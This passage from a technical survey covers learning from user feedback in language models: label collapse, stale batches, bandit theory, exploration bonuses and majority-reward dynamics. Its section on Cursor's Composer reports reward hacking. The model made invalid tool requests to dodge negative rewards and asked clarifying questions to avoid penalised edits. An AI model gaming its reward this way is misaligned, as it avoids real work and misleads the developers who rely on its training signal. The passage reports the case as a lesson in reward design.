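Luo and colleagues also tested a method closer to FP, called critique fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write the comment on a given solution. Its average accuracy was 9.1 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for the untrained starting model. They attribute this to the comments being brief and general, since the method can work well with detailed ones. Another advantage of the memory network is that it can predict a reply only through the probabilities of its labels, so better predictions tend to mean better answers. A language model can learn to write comments without getting better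 at solving problems, and may even get worse.

Combining the prediction of comments with rewards worked much better. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the two 2016 papers as early work on forward prediction and adds the same idea to GRPO. Its 8-billion-parameter model learned both to earn rewards and to predict criticism written by a much larger model. It solved 88 percent of logic puzzles about who is lying, compared with 37 percent for GRPO alone. The gain on a standard set of mathematics problems was smaller, from 52.6 to 56.7 percent. In the paper's examples, written feedback could also break habits such as declaring every problem unsolvable, which is similar to always answering "kitchen".

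Their theory explains why predicting criticism helps early in training. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a method that uses only rewards needs on the order of 100 attempts to estimate how to improve, while criticism provides information after every failure. The proof requires sufficiently varied feedback and assumes that the answers keep coming from roughly the starting model, so it does not cover the late stage when FP failed, where the model was almost perfect and the replies were nearly all alike.

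Song and colleagues did find that success can remove the training signal in their other method, which teaches the model to give its corrected second answer on the first try. When they compared each second answer with the average reward of its group, a group of equally good answers produced no update. If each of four answers has a 95 percent chance of being right, all four are right 81 percent of the time. They fixed this by using the average reward of the first answers as the baseline. Without that change, the model would stop learning from those groups, but unlike the model trained with FP, it would not forget how to answer.

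Models can also learn to predict feedback from software instead of a teacher. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train tool-using models to predict what their tools will return. They combine this with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees the result of an action and the model learns to choose actions as that copy would. Neither part uses rewards. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters completed 4.1 percentage points more customer-service tasks when trained this way than with GRPO, and 6.4 points more than with a method that used self-distillation without predicting the results. Tool outputs may be a safer target than a teacher's replies. A successful database search returns different data for each customer, so even a perfect model would have to take the task into account to predict the results.

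In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation without predicting the user's reply. They show the model the user's next message and measure how it changes the probability of each token in the original answer. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the message made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely. When the message was unrelated to the answer, the measured changes were close to zero. Uninformative replies should therefore change the model little, whereas FP still trains on them.

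They trained four models on 14,000 real conversations and found small improvements on most benchmarks, with a slight loss on mathematics and coding for the smallest model. Other models had written the answers in these conversations, so the training data could not become narrower as the trained model changed. They tested the full loop only with simulated users, where one model learned three preferences in turn over 1,500 interactions and kept the earlier ones. Another reversed what it had learned when the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions. Both results concern answer style, so they don't show whether the method would also preserve a wide range of correct answers.

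## Batch size and how old the data is

Developers who train a model on its users' reactions have to decide how long to use one version before updating it. Li and colleagues point out that updating after every dialogue is hard to organize, because many copies of a chatbot talk to people at once and would all have to stay synchronized. Collecting a large batch of dialogues before each update is easier. But a version that stays in use for a long time keeps giving the same kinds of answers throughout the batch, and the model then trains on answers it might no longer give.

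### Two ways to use a batch

In the online regime of 2016, the system makes a single pass over each batch, updates the model and collects the next batch. In the other regime, each batch is as large as the dataset (about 1,000 questions for the stories), and the system trains the model to convergence on each one. Forward prediction alternated between good and bad rounds in this second regime.

Larger batches make the data off-policy, meaning it comes from a different version of the model than the one in training, if the developers make many updates per batch. Suppose each training step uses 32 examples. A single pass through a batch of 32 dialogues takes one step, which uses answers from the same version it updates. A pass through 1,000 dialogues takes about 31 steps, so the model has already changed 30 times when it reaches the last examples. Training to convergence takes many passes, and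 the final steps may use answers from a version hundreds of steps older. If the developers collect a million dialogues and use them all for one update, the data is still fresh.

In the online regime, batch size had little effect on the accuracy of either RBI or forward prediction. Li and colleagues concluded that their methods needed no correction for old data. But they compared batch sizes for forward prediction on the film questions at an exploration rate of 0.5. Half of those answers were uniformly random whichever version of the model gave them, so the batches could not narrow to a few answers at any size. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a model that doesn't explore.

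RBI can tolerate old data because an answer the teacher rewarded, such as "kitchen", is right for that question no matter which version of the model gave it. An old batch can contain an unhelpful mix of examples, but no false ones. REINFORCE is more sensitive to old data because its updates are correct on average only if the model draws its answers from its current probabilities. If an older version often answered "playground" and the current one almost never does, many of the updates from an old batch will correct a mistake the model now rarely makes.

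### Why RBI needed no random answers in large batches

With small online batches, RBI could get stuck on a few labels unless it sometimes answered at random, but with batches the size of the dataset, it improved steadily without random answers. The table compares its accuracy on the stories after each round with that of a control that imitates answers regardless of reward.

| Round | RBI, Task 6 | Plain imitation, Task 6 | RBI, Task 3 | Plain imitation, Task 3 |
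|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 24% | 95% | 24% |
| 2 | 87% | 23% | 99% | 23% |
| 3 | 90% | 23% | 99% | 23% |
| 4 | 96% | 22% | 99% | 23% |
| 5 | 96% | 23% | 100% | 25% |
| 6 | 98% | 23% | 100% | 25% |

Plain imitation never got far above 17 percent, the accuracy of a random guess among six places, so repeating the process does not help by itself. RBI's lead of 50 points or more in the first round must come from selecting the rewarded answers. The missing rewards in Task 6 slowed RBI's learning but did not prevent it.

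Li and colleagues believe RBI avoided getting stuck because a randomly initialized model gives varied answers, so its first batch contains rewarded examples of many labels. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. An untrained model that chooses evenly among six places gets about 167 of 1,000 questions right, which gives 28 rewarded examples per place, or 14 in Task 6. A batch of 32 yields only about 5 rewarded examples in total, or 3 in Task 6. Five random examples cover between three and four of the six places on average, so the first update already favours some places by chance.

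The real first batch was probably less even than this. RBI reached 81 percent on Task 6 when Weston trained it on a fixed record with 100 right answers per 1,000 questions, spread evenly over the labels. A batch with 167 right answers from an untrained model should have led to a higher score, but the first round of 2016 reached only 74 percent. So its batch probably contained fewer right answers or a more lopsided mix. It still worked better than Weston's record with 10 right answers per 1,000, which led to 59 percent. These are single results, but they suggest that a batch can be far from balanced and still contain enough variety for RBI to improve.

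Batch size may not be the only reason exploration was unnecessary in the dataset-sized regime. An untrained network gives its labels similar scores, so a small update that raises "kitchen" for all questions can make it the greedy choice for many of them. In the online regime, the next batch of answers already reflects that change. In the dataset-sized regime, the answers stay fixed while the network trains to convergence, and the rewarded examples of "bathroom" and "hallway" keep correcting it until it has learned which stories they belong to. Each round therefore works like training on one of Weston's fixed records. The regimes differ in both batch size and the amount of training on each batch, so comparing them does not show which difference made exploration unnecessary.

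If the conjecture is right, large batches will not help a model that is already narrow when it starts, because a model that always answers "kitchen" only collects more examples of "kitchen". A larger batch can help with labels the model still gives occasionally. If the model answers "playground" to one question in 200 and is right a sixth of the time, it gets on average less than one reward for that answer in a batch of 1,000 questions, but about eight in a batch of 10,000.

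Li and colleagues did not test this. Their dataset-sized experiments all began with random weights, whereas developers usually train a chatbot before release, so it starts out strongly favoring certain answers. Their later film experiment started with a trained model, but its earlier training examples protected it from a narrow batch. A direct test would start with a collapsed network and run the dataset-sized experiment without random answers.

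### How few updates a learner needs

Bandit theory also supports rare updates, but only for learners that explore a great deal. In *Batched Bandit Problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) were interested in clinical trials, where doctors treat a group of patients at once and see the results before planning the next group. Their learner has two options and a fixed number of batches. In each batch before the last, it tries both options equally often. If a statistical test after a batch shows that one is better, the learner uses only that one from then on. If no test is conclusive, it spends the last batch on the option with the higher average so far.

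With M batches and n choices, the guaranteed limit on regret (here, the reward lost compared with always choosing the better option) grows roughly like

n^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table gives the size of this expression for a million choices, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Growth | Size for a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | n^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | n^(8/15) | 1,600 |
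| 5 | n^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| No limit | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |

So five batches are almost as good as a million separate updates. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of options K, which multiplies the expression by √K. It proves that on the order of log log n batches are necessary and sufficient to get close to the best possible regret. Letting the learner choose the batch sizes as it goes helps little more. In a simulation with three options and 50,000 choices, a learner using four batches did almost as well as a standard learner that updates after every choice.

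But the batches have to grow quickly. For three batches and a million choices, Gao and colleagues' schedule updates the learner after about 2,700 choices and again after about 139,000. The early batches are short because the learner is still trying all the options equally, which wastes many choices on the inferior ones.

This equal testing is the main difference from RBI. If a greedy learner with two options could not update during a batch, it would choose the same option throughout and learn nothing about the other. A model that answers many questions is better off, since random weights can lead it to give different labels to different stories. Li and colleagues conjecture that this accidental variety does for RBI what equal testing does in the theory. A trained model that has settled on a few labels no longer has this variety and would need random answers to replace it.

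The theory also assumes that the number of choices is known and that the last batch is only for earning rewards, since nothing learned from it will be used. The second assumption doesn't hold for a chatbot that keeps learning after release, because it has no last batch.

### Old answers in language-model training

Large language models generate long answers slowly, so developers often use one group of processors to generate answers while another trains the model. The model therefore always trains on answers from an earlier version of itself. Experiments with this arrangement confirm that a short delay does little harm, but their findings on longer delays conflict with the 2016 results.

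*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model with 410 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The model wrote enough summaries for N updates at a time, with N ranging from 1 to 64. With PPO, a relative of REINFORCE that limits how far each update can move the model, an N of 2 worked about as well as an N of 1, but the summaries got worse as N grew further. Each run had 256 updates, so at an N of 64 the model wrote new summaries only four times. Some of the decline may therefore come from having so few rounds. Larger models tolerated a high N better.

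The closest method to RBI in this study was best-of-2 fine-tuning, in which the model writes two summaries and trains on the one with the higher score. It also lost performance as N grew. RBI tolerates old data better, probably because a correct answer such as "kitchen" stays correct however much the model improves. The better of two old summaries may be worse than what the model would write now, in which case imitating it holds the model back.

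Online DPO's performance fell least as the data got older. It also uses two answers per prompt, but raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen, Weston and colleagues, 2025) used it to test longer delays on a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, varying how many updates passed before the updated model began writing the answers. The table shows the share of math problems the model solved and how often GPT-4 preferred its replies to general requests over a reference model's.

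| Updates before the new version writes answers | Math problems solved | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never replaced | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 | – | 78.7% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |

For mathematics, training on answers up to 100 updates old worked as well as training on fresh ones, within the margin of error. On general requests, a delay of 100 updates made training too unstable with the settings used. This task had only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates used all of them once, so a delay of 100 updates meant about three passes over old answers. Training entirely on answers from the original model was clearly worse on both tasks, which fits RBI's steady gains from one round to the next.

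During the mathematics training, entropy fell substantially whether the model received newer answers of its own to train on every update or every 100 updates. Less frequent replacement therefore did not keep its answers varied. With GRPO, old data can speed up the narrowing. *BAPO* (2025) reports that entropy fell more sharply and training became less stable as the data got older.

A dialogue model that picks one label has an advantage over a language model that generates many tokens, because its old data stays closer to on-policy as it learns. If it becomes 1 percent more likely to say "kitchen", an old example of "kitchen" is still almost exactly on-policy. If a language model becomes 1 percent more likely to choose each of the 500 tokens in a solution, the whole solution becomes about 145 times as likely.

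Importance weighting, which RAFT++ also uses, corrects for such changes by multiplying each update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. But extreme ratios can cause problems of their own. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 30, the batch is statistically equivalent to only about 17 equally weighted answers. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a drop in this number, called the effective sample size, reliably predicts when updates become erratic. Its method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size drops, and training stayed stable with answers 128 steps old.

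Old answers seem to remain informative. In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained language models on solutions from 256 updates earlier. Standard GRPO learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy than with fresh solutions. It ignores some updates on tokens whose probability has changed too much, and with old data this limit excluded many of the tokens the model was most uncertain about. Without the limit, the model initially did much better, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but later collapsed. A more selective limit, which excluded 0.06 percent of tokens instead of 1.22 percent, avoided the collapse and matched the accuracy reached with fresh data.

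*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse to updates that penalize tokens that are already unlikely under the current model. RBI never penalizes tokens, so it cannot fail this way. This may be another reason it needed no correction in 2016, although old data can still harm a method without penalties, as it does with best-of-2 fine-tuning.

### Why a batch size means little without a learning rate

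A hundred small updates may change a model less than ten large ones. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested this by varying the learning rate and the number of updates before a new version of the model took over writing responses. They use "collapse" to mean a sudden, severe drop in reward, which is different from label collapse.

Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between new versions of the model. In the main experiment, the highest stable learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁷ with a new version every 8 updates, and half that with one every 16. With a new version every 32 updates, the larger of two LLaMA models collapsed after 320 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁷, but was still stable after about 1,400 at 0.8 × 10⁻⁷.

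Among the runs that collapsed, the time until the collapse depended only on the learning rate. It was 32 updates at 10⁻⁶ and 320 at 10⁻⁷, however often a new version took over. These times are approximate because a collapse could be detected only when a new version took over. Before collapsing, the runs often improved like stable ones. Lowering the learning rate may therefore only postpone a collapse, and a few good rounds do not prove that the settings are safe.

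Li and colleagues' 2016 finding that batch size made little difference thus applies to the learning rates and amounts of training they used. A small network learning to choose a label may well tolerate a wide range of both, but the finding is not a general rule. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), going from 4 to 16 updates per batch lowered the average accuracy of all three methods tested on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. However, *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* concludes that using only fresh answers is wasteful when generating them takes a lot of compute. When a chatbot has few users, their reactions are scarce, so the same reasoning would favour using each one more than once.

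### Updating a product every few hours

A company with enough users can train on batches that are both large and recent. The developers of the code editor Cursor describe two models that they train on real users' reactions. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. They need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step, so roughly 25 to 33 million requests arrive per step.

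They train Tab with a policy-gradient method, the family to which REINFORCE belongs, and want fresh data because the method requires answers from the version it updates. In a simplified example of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

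so the model gains by showing only suggestions with at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

This reward doesn't account for the feedback lost when Tab shows no suggestion, since users can't accept or reject what they don't see. If Tab learned to show nothing for some programming language because its suggestions there were poor, it would get little evidence that they had since improved. Sampling leaves some chance of a suggestion, but that chance shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to showing nothing. Fresh data doesn't solve this, because the newest version also rarely makes suggestions for that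 language.

The second model, Composer, carries out longer programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go out every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. The batches have to be large because the rewards are noisy. The developers keep the data almost entirely on-policy because they expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

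A test gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. These measures cover whether users got better results, but not how varied the model's solutions remained.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. At first, the developers discarded every example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. RBI can safely discard failures because it discards all of them, but when training penalizes ordinary failures and ignores one kind, each penalty shifts some probability toward that kind. The developers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

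In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. One kind of response was replacing the others, as with a model that always answers "kitchen", but here the reward itself favoured that response. Random edits would have earned more penalties and made the model even more likely to ask questions. The developers noticed the decline because they tracked how often Composer edited code, and they stopped it by changing the reward.

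## Exploring when answers are written rather than picked from a list

A model that chooses among six places can explore by naming one at random, and it will be right one time in six. A language model writes its answer token by token, choosing each one from a vocabulary of about 150,000. That allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ different answers of ten tokens, almost all of them gibberish. If the model explored by choosing tokens at random, users would reject practically every answer, and it would learn nothing about the sensible answers it had neglected.

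Even rare random tokens damage most long answers. If a model replaces each token with a random one 1 percent of the time, 72 percent of its 32-token answers contain no random token, but only 0.7 percent of its 500-token answers do. Exploration therefore has to start from text to which the model already assigns a reasonable probability, and developers have several ways to make that text more varied. They can raise the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax, to even out the probabilities. If "kitchen" leads the other five places by 2 points, it has a probability of 60 percent at a temperature of 1 and 35 percent at a temperature of 2. Developers can also add an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, or a novelty bonus, which rewards answers that differ from the model's usual ones. Other options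 are to penalize repeated answers or to penalize the model for moving far from its original probabilities.

An entropy bonus still pushes probability toward nonsense, since it treats all tokens alike. *TRE* (2026) tested several strengths of the bonus on number puzzles. The mildest helped when answers were limited to 32 tokens but not when the limit was 512, and a strong one cut performance by 30 percent even at 32. The usable range can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained normally with a bonus coefficient of 0.001, but at 0.005 its entropy exploded after 40 steps. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows that entropy can continue to rise until a model chooses all tokens with equal probability.

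Sampling from the model's own probabilities avoids most of the nonsense, but it can only find answers the model is still reasonably likely to write. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 50 steps without an error 8 percent of the time. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that efficient exploration requires a starting model that already gives good responses enough probability. Exploring with uniform random labels has no such requirement, so it can correct even a model that is certain of "kitchen".

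### Counting final answers

A novelty bonus needs a way to decide whether two texts count as the same answer. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compare only the final answers. Solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in wording, but each ends in a number or a formula. Even with many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. These final answers serve as something like a list of labels, except that each question has its own list, which the model discovers by sampling.

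They first used these counts to track how answers narrow during GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each stage, they compared the number of training questions the model had solved at least once so far with the number an untrained model solved in as many attempts. The model in training was ahead at first, but eventually it had solved fewer questions than the untrained model.

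If each question had its own parameters, training should never fall behind in this way. GRPO learns nothing from a question while all the solutions are wrong, so the model would keep answering unsolved questions as it did before training. But the trained model gave fewer different answers to these questions than the untrained model did. Song and colleagues conclude that the model narrows its answers on solved questions and this narrowing spreads to unsolved ones. The shared bias in the "kitchen" example works the same way. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a parameter shared across many problems drives collapse in models that train without right answers.

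To counteract the narrowing, Song and colleagues added a bonus of

1/√N

where N is the number of times the model has given that final answer to that question. The bonus is 1 for a count of one, 0.5 for a count of four and 0.1 for a count of 100. A model could collect it by attaching an unusual number to an otherwise unchanged solution. To prevent this, they updated the model only on the reasoning and not on the final answer itself.

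With this bonus, the models solved more training questions but did not reliably do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated wrong answers caused this. A single zero from a reliable checker proves an answer wrong, but the bonus still rewards the model for repeating it, though less each time. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. On the harder of two question sets they subtracted 0.5, so the bonus raises an answer's reward until its fourth use and lowers it after that. On the easier set they subtracted 1, so the bonus only penalizes repetition. They dropped the bonus whenever all the solutions to a question were right, because it would have penalized the model for repeating the right answer.

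This method encourages exploration over the history of training. A second method compares only the eight solutions in the current batch for a question, and each solution loses 1/8 for every other one with the same final answer. Neither kind of exploration ensures the other. A model could earn the history bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times, which leaves no variety within the batch. It could also avoid the batch penalty by repeating the same eight different answers in every round, without ever trying anything new.

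The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over three runs and several sets of competition problems. In each cell, the first number is pass@1, the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt. The second is pass@32, the percentage it solves at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model and training questions | GRPO | With history bonus | With batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier | 21.5 / 39.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
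| Llama, harder | 19.6 / 36.2 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
| Qwen, easier | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
| Qwen, harder | 39.9 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The batch penalty gave the best pass@32 in all four cases. It also added variety where it was most useful, on unsolved questions. With the penalty, the Qwen model gave 5.4 different answers in eight attempts at these questions, compared with 4.8 under plain GRPO. On solved questions, it gave about 2.3 with either method.

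But exploration only slowed the narrowing. In all four cases, plain GRPO's best pass@32 during training (46.5, 47.4, 63.4 and 62.7 percent) was higher than the batch penalty's final score. Stopping plain GRPO early would have preserved more solutions than training with the batch penalty to the end, although developers would need a good test set to know when to stop.

Song and colleagues also prove that counting final answers is not enough. Suppose only one of K texts leads to the right answer, and learning from one text has no effect on the others. In the worst case, any learner needs on the order of K attempts to find that text, however few final answers there are. But if seeing an answer once lets the learner recognize every text that leads to it, the loss over T attempts grows only like √(mT log T), where m is the number of final answers. The method therefore relies on the network to generalize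 between solutions. Shared parameters make this possible, but they also let narrowing on one question spread to others.

Another way to avoid rewarding repeated mistakes is to reward novelty only in correct solutions. In *ExTra* (2026), such a reward raised the average first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters by 4.0 points over GRPO, and its pass@16 by 4.2 points. Adding a second technique increased these gains to 4.9 and 6.8 points.

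Most requests to a chatbot have no final answer to count. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a trained classifier to group responses by meaning and rewards each response for both its quality and its difference from the rest. If only two of four responses mean the same thing, each of those two gets a diversity score of 2/3 because it differs from two of the other three. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead measures novelty from the model's internal representation of a response. Both methods extend exploration to open-ended text, but each relies on a model to determine which differences matter, whereas a program can check whether two numerical answers are equal.

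### When the model's own majority decides the reward

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how much exploration a model needs when it trains on agreement among its own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model writes a group of answers to a question and earns a reward for each one that matches the most frequent answer. This method doesn't require users or known correct answers.

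When a model collapses under user feedback, it lacks data on its other answers, and occasionally answering "bathroom" at random can supply some. Under a majority reward, the collapsed model is rewarded for answering "kitchen" to every question, and an occasional "bathroom" earns nothing even when it is right. To prevent collapse in this case, exploration has to be strong enough to counteract the reward itself.

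Hwang and Hwang study a single question with its own scores and n possible answers. In their simplest version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. Exploration pulls the probabilities toward an even spread with a strength c. If the leading answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the reward and the pull balance when

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

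The right-hand side is 1/n when the leading answer is no more likely than the rest. It peaks at n/(4(n − 1)) when that answer has half the probability. These two values separate three regimes, which for six answers look like this:

| Strength of the pull | Where the model settles |
|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | One answer has at least 83% |
| 0.17 to 0.30 | Either an even spread or one answer with 50 to 83%, depending on the start |
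| Above 0.30 | Every answer has 17% |

At a strength of 0.25, for example, a model that starts with "kitchen" at 25 percent and the other places equal returns to an even spread. If "kitchen" starts at 35 percent, it rises to about 70 percent. The dividing line is just under 30 percent. Narrowing is therefore easiest to prevent early in training. A strength slightly above 0.17 is enough while the probabilities are still nearly even, but once one answer has half the probability, it takes a strength above 0.30 to bring it back down.

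In the third regime, the model avoids collapse only because it guesses evenly among all the answers, so it has learned nothing. The thresholds also depend on the reward. With ten answers and groups of 16 samples, they are 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward but 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority reward, so a strength that works for one can fail for the other. These numbers are not exploration rates for a chatbot that learns from its users.

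### Why temperature doesn't prevent collapse

Hwang and Hwang prove that in their model, if developers use the same temperature to sample answers and to compute the updates, raising it changes only the speed of training and so does not prevent narrowing. A higher temperature makes rare answers more frequent because it divides all the scores by a larger number, which brings them closer together. Training then drives the scores further apart again, because the leading answer remains the most likely at any temperature and earns the most reward.

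In 62 of 64 small simulations with various temperatures, starting points and training methods, the model collapsed onto the same answer. In one set, more random sampling sped up the collapse. The model became 99.9 percent certain, measured at a temperature of 1, after 950 steps of training at a temperature of 1, 300 steps at 1.2 and 100 steps at 2.

A higher temperature may be more useful with user feedback. It flattens the model's probabilities at the start, so a right answer that the model rarely gives has more chances to earn a reward before nearly all the probability shifts to another answer.

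### Adding the bonus before or after normalization

A bonus for rare answers can prevent collapse, but how strong it must be depends on where developers add it. GRPO normalizes rewards by dividing by their standard deviation within the group. When nearly all the answers are the same, that deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies the differences between rewards.

Suppose seven of eight solutions give the leading answer and one gives another. The leading answer earns a majority reward of 1 and the other earns 0. Hwang and Hwang's bonus is the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, multiplied by a coefficient. The rare answer's bonus is therefore larger by log 7, or 1.95, times the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.6, its bonus is 1.17 higher, which outweighs the reward difference of 1. If the developers add the bonus before the division, the division scales both differences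 equally, so the rare answer stays ahead.

If the bonus is added after the division, it is still worth 1.17, but the reward difference has already grown from 1 to 3.02. The leading answer therefore keeps the higher total reward, and the model continues to collapse. To prevent this, the bonus coefficient must exceed 0.51 when the bonus is added before the division and 1.55 when it is added after. A model that still gives varied answers needs a somewhat lower coefficient in the second case, about 1.38 for free-form text.

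Experiments agreed well with these predictions. In one, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, in groups of 8 to 64 samples. Every run that started with varied answers collapsed when the coefficient was 20 percent below the predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 20 percent above. The experiment also produced label collapse, as in the "kitchen" example. Of ten runs that collapsed under the agreement reward, nine ended with the same favourite letter for all 64 questions, and the tenth with the same letter for 92 percent of them. The theory does not predict this because it treats each question separately, whereas the model used shared parameters to answer them all.

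### The trade-off on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 128 problems from MATH-500, a standard collection. They chose the problems so that the model's most frequent answer was wrong on about half of them. The model wrote eight solutions per problem for 200 training steps. The table gives averages over five or six runs for each kind of training.

| | Before training | No bonus | Bonus after division | Bonus before division |
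|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | – | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Problems collapsed onto one answer | 0% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 0.6% |
| Pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Pass@32 | 81.6% | 56.1% | 57.2% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a scoring model picks one of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 52.8% | 56.9% |

Without an effective bonus, pass@1 rose by about 13 points, but the model had probably learned little mathematics. Before training, its most frequent answer was right on 54 percent of the problems, while a single sample was right only 35 percent of the time. A model can close most of that gap by always giving its most frequent answer. It then stops solving the problems where that answer is wrong, and pass@32 falls by 25 points.

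Adding the bonus before the division prevented the collapse and more than half of the drop in pass@32, but it gave up nearly all of the improvement in pass@1. The collapsed model is better for someone who reads one answer, but the model with the bonus still produces more of the right answers, which makes it better for a system that can check many answers or a chatbot that will later learn from its users. The untrained model did even better than the model with the bonus, both in pass@32 and when a scoring model picked the answer. Raising the coefficient to 0.8 increased pass@32 to 76.2 percent, but pass@1 dropped to 24.3 percent, and in one of three runs the model stopped giving its answers in the required format.

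These results come from one small model and a deliberately difficult selection of problems. *ExTra* checked solutions against known answers, rewarded novelty only in correct ones, and improved both measures, so exploring does not have to lower pass@1. Here the bonus had to counteract a reward that favoured the majority answer whether or not it was right.

### One reaction and seven private attempts

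GRPO and the methods built on it compare several answers to the same question, but a user typically judges only one. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that works with files to produce things such as spreadsheets and research reports, and that receives one score and one comment per task.

They let the assistant explore after it has delivered its work:

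1. The system saves a copy of the task's files. The assistant completes the task once, and the user returns a score and a comment.
2. The assistant attempts the same task seven more times in separate copies of the files, without seeing the feedback.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the delivered work and the feedback, and writes a list of criteria.
4. The frozen copy scores each of the seven attempts against these criteria, usually taking the median of three scores.
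5. A GRPO-style update trains the assistant on the seven attempts and their scores.

The user never sees the seven attempts, which avoids the main drawback of ε-greedy choice. But the assistant has to learn from scores that don't come from users.

Tan and colleagues built 1,800 research tasks and 2,000 office tasks for training, plus 200 of each for testing. A larger language model with a hidden list of criteria played the user. The table shows average test scores out of 100 on the research tasks for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small Google model.

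| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.3 |
| Delivered attempt only (REINFORCE++) | 37.0 |
| Delivered attempt only, twice as many updates | 38.4 |
| Three private attempts | 33.9 |
| Five private attempts | 36.5 |
| Seven private attempts | 41.2 |
| Seven private attempts, criteria written without the feedback | 37.4 |

With three or five private attempts, the assistant did worse than one that learned only from the delivered attempt and the user's score. With seven, it did better, but most of that advantage disappeared without the user's feedback. A second run with seven attempts and the tasks in a different order scored 40.7. On the office tasks, the assistant scored 46.8 with seven private attempts, 44.5 when it learned from the delivered attempt, and 40.2 without training.

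In an analysis of 100 research tasks, the seven private attempts at each task had an average true score of 29.9, but the best of each seven averaged 60.1. The attempt that the frozen model rated highest averaged 50.2 when the model's criteria drew on the feedback and 44.1 when they did not. Tan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between finding better attempts and misjudging them. They prove that if every self-assigned score is within e of the true one, apart from an error common to the whole group, the highest-rated attempt has a true score at most 2e below the best. Exploration helps when the additional attempts raise the best available score by more than 2e.

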